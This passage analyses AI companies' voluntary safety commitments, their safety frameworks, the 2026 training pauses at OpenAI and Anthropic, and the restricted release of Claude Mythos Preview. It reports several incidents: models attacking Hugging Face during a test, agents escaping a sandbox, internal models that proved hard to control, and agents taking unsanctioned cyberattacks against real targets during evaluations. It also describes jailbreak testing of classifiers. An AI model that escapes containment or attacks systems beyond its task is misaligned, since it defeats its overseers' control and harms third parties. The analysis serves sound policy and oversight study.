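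The wording also left gaps through which capabilities could spread. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so those promises didn't apply to a company that only matched GPT-4. The September version moved the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. The third commitment concerned "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so companies promised to protect the weights they wanted to keep secret but weren't discouraged from publishing any. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model three days before it signed.

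### Scoring the sixteen signatories

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on these promises. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scores all 16 companies on every one. A company gets a point only if its own public documents show that it has done what the indicator describes. Leaks, journalism, outside analysis and anything gathered after 31 December 2024 don't count.

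The average score was 52%, or a percentage point or two higher in other versions of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 points). Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. Average scores for individual commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
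| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The three indicators for weight security were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Sixteen companies could therefore have earned 48 points, and they earned eight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each, Amazon and Google got one each, and the other 11 companies got none. (Parts of the paper give the average as 23%, because they award Palantir full marks for not being a frontier developer.)

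This commitment bears most directly on proliferation, because it is the only one of the eight aimed at keeping a capability from leaving the developer's control. A thief needs to succeed at only one of the companies with a sufficiently capable model, so a high score at OpenAI does little good if a close rival has weak security.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, though, because security teams have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker. Some of the 11 also had little to steal because they built few models or, like Meta, gave away the weights of their main models. It is more worrying that, even with the leading developers included, Anthropic was the only one that had publicly indicated by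 the end of 2024 that it had an insider-threat programme for its models.

### What the scores can and cannot show

The study measures what companies disclosed, but only the sixth commitment was a promise to disclose. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it didn't say which risks they covered. Anthropic got no point for restricting access to its model weights because its policy described access controls without mentioning weights specifically. Both companies may still have been keeping their promises.

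The scoring can also be too generous. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a government-run consortium. Meta earned one for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms hides abuse from investigators. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this case and wonder whether promises as vague as "protecting children" mean much.

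Some indicators fit some companies badly. A company that makes no sound or images automatically passed all four watermarking indicators, which explains much of the 92%. In the version that credits Palantir for weight security, half of the company's 14 points are for things it doesn't do.

Two of the researchers scored every item separately before the whole team settled the differences, and they agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The paper calls this substantial, but two people awarding each point by coin flip would agree on about 50%, so 76% is only about halfway between chance and full agreement. Small differences between companies' scores are therefore unreliable, though the gap between OpenAI and Apple is surely real.

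The biggest limitation is the lack of a comparison group. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical plants outside it, but here every company had signed, and nobody had scored them beforehand. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 44%. Wang and colleagues think this is more likely because the first group's business already suited the promises than because those companies had been committed for longer. For instance, every company reported its models' capabilities, but they probably would have done so without a pledge because it advertises their products.

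Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored an average of 74%, compared with about 40% for other companies. Membership itself earned points on two information-sharing indicators, but those are worth less than seven percentage points, so most of the gap must have other causes. The forum's members are also the largest developers, with more staff to write documentation and more reason to expect scrutiny.

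On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. Their replies contained more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues rejected this claim because they took the commitment to mean sharing more than what is already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but hadn't specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic has a page that lists what it has done to meet each of its commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to other companies, though they note that it doesn't prove the commitments were kept. They wanted every signatory to publish such a report within about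 six months.

### The Seoul commitments

There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises when governments met in Seoul in May 2024. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's testing institute this access. When the magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, the government replied that the new agreements "speak for themselves".

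The new agreements were better drafted. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu (now Z.AI) from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and say what the company would do if a model reached them. Companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

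Each company set its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and could change its approach later if it published its reasons. But a deadline for a public document is something that anyone can check. Four more companies joined, which brought the total to 20, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research group that tests frontier models, shows who had delivered shortly after the deadline:

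- **Published a framework:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (a draft).
- **Published something else:** IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI on its devices.
- **Published nothing of the kind:** 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard and found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. The text set no penalty for being late. xAI later finished its framework, but in December 2025 METR still listed the same six companies as having none. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the six included all three Chinese signatories.

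Companies that published a framework didn't always keep the rest of the promise either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 policies and for halting development in eight, although every signatory had promised to be ready to do both. Eleven policies included measures to protect model weights. On paper, this is better than the White House scores, but the policies only describe what companies plan, so outsiders can't judge from them how well the defences work.

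*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the same 12 documents against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young field, but a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't only because nobody knew what to write.

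### Company practice in 2026

The newest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, and none got higher than a C- in that area.

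The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and some of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential, so the scores are best read as informed opinion. They aren't comparable with the White House percentages and can't show whether practice has improved since 2024.

The index also includes companies that never signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba made neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, yet both ranked above Mistral, a Seoul signatory that came last. Alibaba also ranked above xAI, another signatory. The four companies that signed both sets of commitments took the top four places, but they were already among the largest and most closely watched developers. Nine companies are far too few to show whether signing made a difference. The Future of Life Institute attributes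 the Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation, not to the companies' own leadership on safety.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. It is hard to say whether any of these changes broke the Seoul commitments, because the text allows a company to revise its approach and nobody decides when a revision becomes a breach.

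### The commitments against the five-part test

| Part of enforcement | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | Few; most commitments set no standard for success | Clear on publishing by a date; companies set their own risk thresholds |
| Detection | Weak, since only one commitment required public reports | Easy for a missing framework, hard for one that a company ignores |
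| Independent judge | None | None |
| Cost or stop | Reputation only | Reputation only |
| Reach | 16 companies, none of them Chinese | 20 companies, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba |

The Seoul column is better, and the improvement seems to have had some effect. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that companies had announced over half of the existing frameworks in 2025, probably partly because of a deadline in February. So a clear promise that outsiders can easily check does appear to influence companies with a reputation to protect, even without a fine.

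The signatories that responded were the wrong ones for containing dangerous capabilities. Of the six that published nothing, all but Inflection release open-weight models. By June 2026, Z.AI had helped write a general guide to managing open-weight risks but had still not published its own framework, more than a year after promising one.

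## Company safety frameworks and the pauses of 2026

A safety framework lets a company decide how it will respond to a dangerous capability before it has a finished model and customers waiting. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back some training for safety reasons, which lets us compare what they promised with what they did.

### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, worked in four steps from October 2024 until early 2026.

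1. **Threshold.** Anthropic named an ability that would call for stronger protection, such as giving serious help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon. Its board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors.
2. **Evaluation.** Staff tested each substantially stronger model for signs that it was close to the threshold. Outside experts could help but had no vote.
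3. **Safeguard.** Crossing a threshold triggered a security standard, which concerned how hard the weights were to steal, or a deployment standard, which concerned how hard the model was to misuse, or both. Staff then had to show that the company met it.
4. **Decision.** The chief executive and another Anthropic executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. If they weren't, Anthropic had to restrict the model or hold it back.

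Anthropic first applied its stricter standard in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological weapons threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution. An ambiguous test result led to more protection, as one would hope. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against some insiders who already had access to systems handling the weights. The change may well have been sensible, but Anthropic made it alone and just before it had to meet the standard.

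OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. Under its 2025 version, a staff Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework requires safeguards before release for a model with a "High" capability, and also during development for one with a "Critical" capability, because such a model could do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

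California's frontier AI law now obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers still write them.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic modelled its 2023 policy on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level of AI capability required its own precautions, and Anthropic said it would have to pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities advanced faster than it could put those precautions in place. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary commercial competition did not qualify, and even in an emergency Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

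The 2024 version kept a commitment to pause, but if a required safeguard wasn't ready, Anthropic could now use a temporary measure that it judged to give the same assurance. The company also reviewed its own record and admitted some small lapses, including one set of tests finished three days late. A footnote went much further than the 2023 emergency exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its model would then add little to the total risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

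Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it recommended for the whole industry, and moved the strictest safeguards to the recommendations. TIME reported that Anthropic still committed to delaying development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic would therefore have no such duty if it was level with its rivals or believed it was.

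Anthropic's reasons included the two described earlier: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, and no company could reach the highest level of security alone. Anthropic also said that its original policy had been partly a bet that governments would turn voluntary standards into rules for everyone, but that by 2026 the US government was more focused on competitiveness and growth.

I find no contradiction between those reasons and sincere concern about safety, but they do change what an outsider can rely on.

 

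Someone could in principle show that Anthropic had broken its 2023 policy by identifying a model that lacked a promised safeguard. To show a breach of the 2026 policy, they would also have to know what Anthropic's leaders thought about their position in the AI race.

This difference mattered in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). In the 2024 version, a similar threshold had required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing the model's weights.

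### When a rival takes fewer precautions

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left themselves room to respond to careless competitors, though on different terms.

| Company and version | What allows an adjustment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
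| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it adds no meaningful risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other relevant developers don't adopt similar protections | None comparable to OpenAI's |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully drafted. It requires the company to announce any adjustment, so outsiders would at least know that the rule had changed. Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did, without requiring a particular rival to do a particular thing first.

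All three clauses rest on the argument from marginal risk. Once attackers can use a rival's unfiltered model, a company that keeps its own filters loses customers without preventing much harm. This argument becomes a problem when several companies use it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a careless developer's safeguards stop 30% of misuse attempts and OpenAI's stop 95%. If OpenAI judged that the total risk would barely change, it could lower its figure to 40% and still be more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind would then see two developers with weak safeguards instead of one, and would have a stronger reason to relax its own.

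The company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether the conditions for doing so are met. None of the clauses lets an outside body decide whether a rival's safeguards are worse or whether the extra risk is small. The clauses also do nothing to make the careless rival improve its safeguards.

### OpenAI stops some training, twice

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. *OpenAI Announces Another "Pause in Frontier Model Training"?* (Cailian Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI would suspend any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls.

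Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the evidence about Astra, and an incident in which the company's models had attacked the hosting site Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success.) Yicai's *OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks* (Liu, 2026) reported that some of this work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected a new model soon and said the pause would affect later releases.

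The public therefore learned about the two weeks only after they had passed. Cailian Press had to infer that the pause must have begun at least two weeks earlier.

OpenAI's restart came with a new monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimated that the system would need extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Its willingness to take on this lasting expense suggests that it wanted more than good publicity.

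Despite the improvements, OpenAI's agents again got out of a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, in September, and the company paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that this pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Frontier training restarted without live internet access.

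The August pause is probably the best evidence that a framework can affect a company's conduct. OpenAI had defined a threshold in advance, saw signs that a model had reached it, and restricted both its own research and the model's release. The framework's effect is hard to isolate, since the attack on Hugging Face would have been a strong reason to stop without one. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

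### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and the security of its weights. According to the paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision.

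Anthropic took several other steps at the same time:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, improved. Constantin reports that some launches slipped as a result.
- It began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens in previous months. Many came from teams that push capabilities forward, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
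- For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment.

Customers kept the models they already had. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay. Amodei still calls stopping altogether "infeasible and undesirable", but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

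The 2026 policy does not appear to have required the delay. Anthropic decided that its next generation needed a higher standard than it had at the time, and gave itself more time to reach it. In February the company had withdrawn a promise to pause, but in November it chose to delay anyway. This suggests that the written promise may matter less than who runs the company and what they currently believe.

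### What six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the 42-day delay into its model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length.

This estimate assumes that research and development continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods, with help from existing models, and the big run can use whatever they have found when it begins. A halt to all research would have a much larger effect, but Anthropic did not announce one. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The figure is also the median of an uncertain forecast, so the exact number of days is unreliable, but it would have to be wrong by a factor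 of ten for the delay to reach even a month.

The 14-day wait may matter more, because Anthropic would apply it again with each new model. Lifland's group estimates that if a company kept this up throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

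Amodei wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. Even that falls short of his own goal. He argued in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would add about four months. Lifland's group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, so it has reason to find small steps inadequate. Häggström (2026) is harsher, writing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day offer nearly leaves him speechless.

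Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. Because its rivals keep working, a company that pauses for six weeks can lose much of its lead, but the pause hardly delays the arrival of dangerous AI.

If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, a dangerous capability is less likely to spread through theft, even if the capability arrives on almost the same date. Counting days of delay misses this benefit, which was part of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. Amodei reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but outsiders can't estimate the chance of theft from that number without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

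### The cost of stopping and the power to restart

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down when it was awkward to tell shareholders that a product would be late. Some of OpenAI's investors were already disappointed. Liu cites reports that its revenue had grown by 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but that its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks before its announcement. In terms of the deterrence condition, both companies passed up at least some of *g* although no law threatened them with *F*.

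It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the essay contained other news that may have moved the price. But if investors reward a company for looking careful, a modest delay may be in its short-term interest. That would be good for safety as long as the companies that look careful actually are.

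It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a pause is genuine. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its time and computing power on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Liu describes a similar suspicion about OpenAI, with some observers wondering whether a company might use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. There is no sign that either company faked a pause.

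Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. They could check whether a training run had really stopped, but they could not prevent it from restarting. Anthropic can begin training in January if it is satisfied, just as OpenAI chose when to resume its own.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company sometimes does the right thing at considerable sacrifice and at other times disappoints, which the record seems to support. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a drawback of Anthropic's whole strategy. Leading the race gives a company more influence over others' safety practices, but it also gives them a reason to race harder. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

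Many people inside the companies doubt that restraint by individual companies can be enough. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development as a whole.

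Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back, and six days later it announced the delay.

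Employees are best placed to restrain a developer without the law's help, because they can see breaches that outsiders would miss and can refuse to take part. But Axios did not describe them as having a veto, and employees of one company have no influence over another. Staff have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent misuse by customers and distillation through a public service, but not theft or independent development.

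## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The general-purpose model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

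The restricted release was meant to give defenders time. The flaws were already in the software, and Anthropic expected that other developers, perhaps including some who didn't care about safe release, would soon have models able to find them. If defenders could search first, there would be less left to exploit. Anthropic more or less took the spread of the capability for granted, and Glasswing was an attempt to reduce the resulting damage.

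### Evidence for the danger

There was good evidence for Mythos Preview's claimed ability, but a company can also get a lot of publicity by calling its own product too dangerous to sell. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer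 Willison (2026) looked up the OpenBSD fix and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Willison recognized the publicity value but thought the caution was justified.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the model faced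 no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the first version had failed, in three of ten. A rule that requires testing only when a company launches a new model would miss an improvement like this.

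### OpenAI's rival model

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a rival with comparable cyber capabilities, in late April, about 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview but fewer than the newer one. AISI also tested both models on six exercises that would take human experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its cap on how much text the model could process.

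The 16 days understate Anthropic's lead somewhat, because it had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement (OpenBSD published its fix on 25 March). The lead over OpenAI was still probably a matter of weeks. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, because it concerned "many" companies and its window opened only at the start of December 2026. For anyone planning defences, though, it matters more when the first careless rival catches up than when many companies do.

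OpenAI also took precautions, but it released its model more widely. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Defenders who passed identity checks could get a version that refused less often, under a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a request for an exploit of a published flaw: the standard model declined, while the vetted user got working code to test a repair. In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a still more permissive model, for a small group protecting critical infrastructure. Neowin contrasted OpenAI, which had opened an earlier security model to thousands of developers, with Anthropic, which limited access to a select few.

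AISI's scores measure skill and do not show how well OpenAI's filters kept ordinary users from accessing that skill. If the filters were weak, Anthropic's restraint provided very little protection after late April, and Anthropic could not strengthen those filters.

OpenAI's models kept advancing. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability had worried OpenAI in August, launched unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That result describes the model's conduct and does not provide a score to compare with Mythos Preview's.

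### A public version after nine weeks

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that a general release would need safeguards that it had not yet built and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had built either. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on the speed of the change.

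Anthropic said at the launch that it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were now strong enough. Outside testers had been attacking them for weeks, so the safeguards must have been nearly finished on 2 June, which makes that day's statement puzzling. Anthropic had not published a standard for "strong enough", so nobody outside the company could check whether the safeguards met it.

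The main safeguard was a set of classifiers. When one detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. Participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test.

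Glasswing partners could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. From then on, Anthropic's restriction depended much more on classifiers. In April an attacker would have needed an account at a partner organisation, but in June anybody could open an account and try to get past the classifiers.

Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control order that barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

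The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

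This was a form of enforcement, since someone outside the company stopped a release. But Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and no independent body judged whether the jailbreak was serious. The order also covered only Anthropic's models. If the company was right about GPT-5.5, an attacker could have done the same thing with that model, which stayed on sale. Anthropic is not a neutral party, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair statutory process.

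Anthropic kept the two-track arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's November pause on general releases suggests that its confidence in June did not extend to its next models.

### The access incident

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted users. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, and had used it regularly since.

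Quiroz-Gutierrez, relaying Bloomberg's account, writes that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's online location, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration backed up the story. The group had reportedly not used the model for hacking. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems, and told reporters that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or beyond the vendor, according to The Next Web.

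The group could use the model but did not have a copy of it, so Anthropic could still shut them out. The public learned about the group's access two weeks later, from a reporter. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". He also concluded that China must have got in, but offered no evidence beyond the forum group's success.

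More Glasswing partners can fix more software, but each one is another route by which outsiders could get access to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does so is about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. In June Anthropic added around 150 organisations, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

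Even an authorised user can lose control of a model. AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in the incident. AISI is about as trustworthy a recipient as Anthropic could have picked, yet it had to tighten the security of its testing afterwards.

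### Theft of the weights

Stealing the weights would be much worse than borrowing an account, because Anthropic could not shut the thief out. RAND's 2024 study of the problem ranks defences by the attackers they should be able to stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professionals looking for easy targets;
3. criminal groups and insiders;
4. ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers;
5. those hackers' top-priority operations.

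Anthropic's stricter security standard, in force since May 2025, aims to stop criminal groups and many insiders but not a determined state or the most sophisticated insiders. That goal is somewhere near the third level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended only the second level for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and kept higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These are only aims, and the White House signatories had averaged 17% on weight security.

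Partners could reach Mythos Preview through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own, so keeping the weights safe may depend on those companies' defences too. A model this good at finding ways into computers would also help anyone trying to steal the next model.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The large companies made good use of their head start. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

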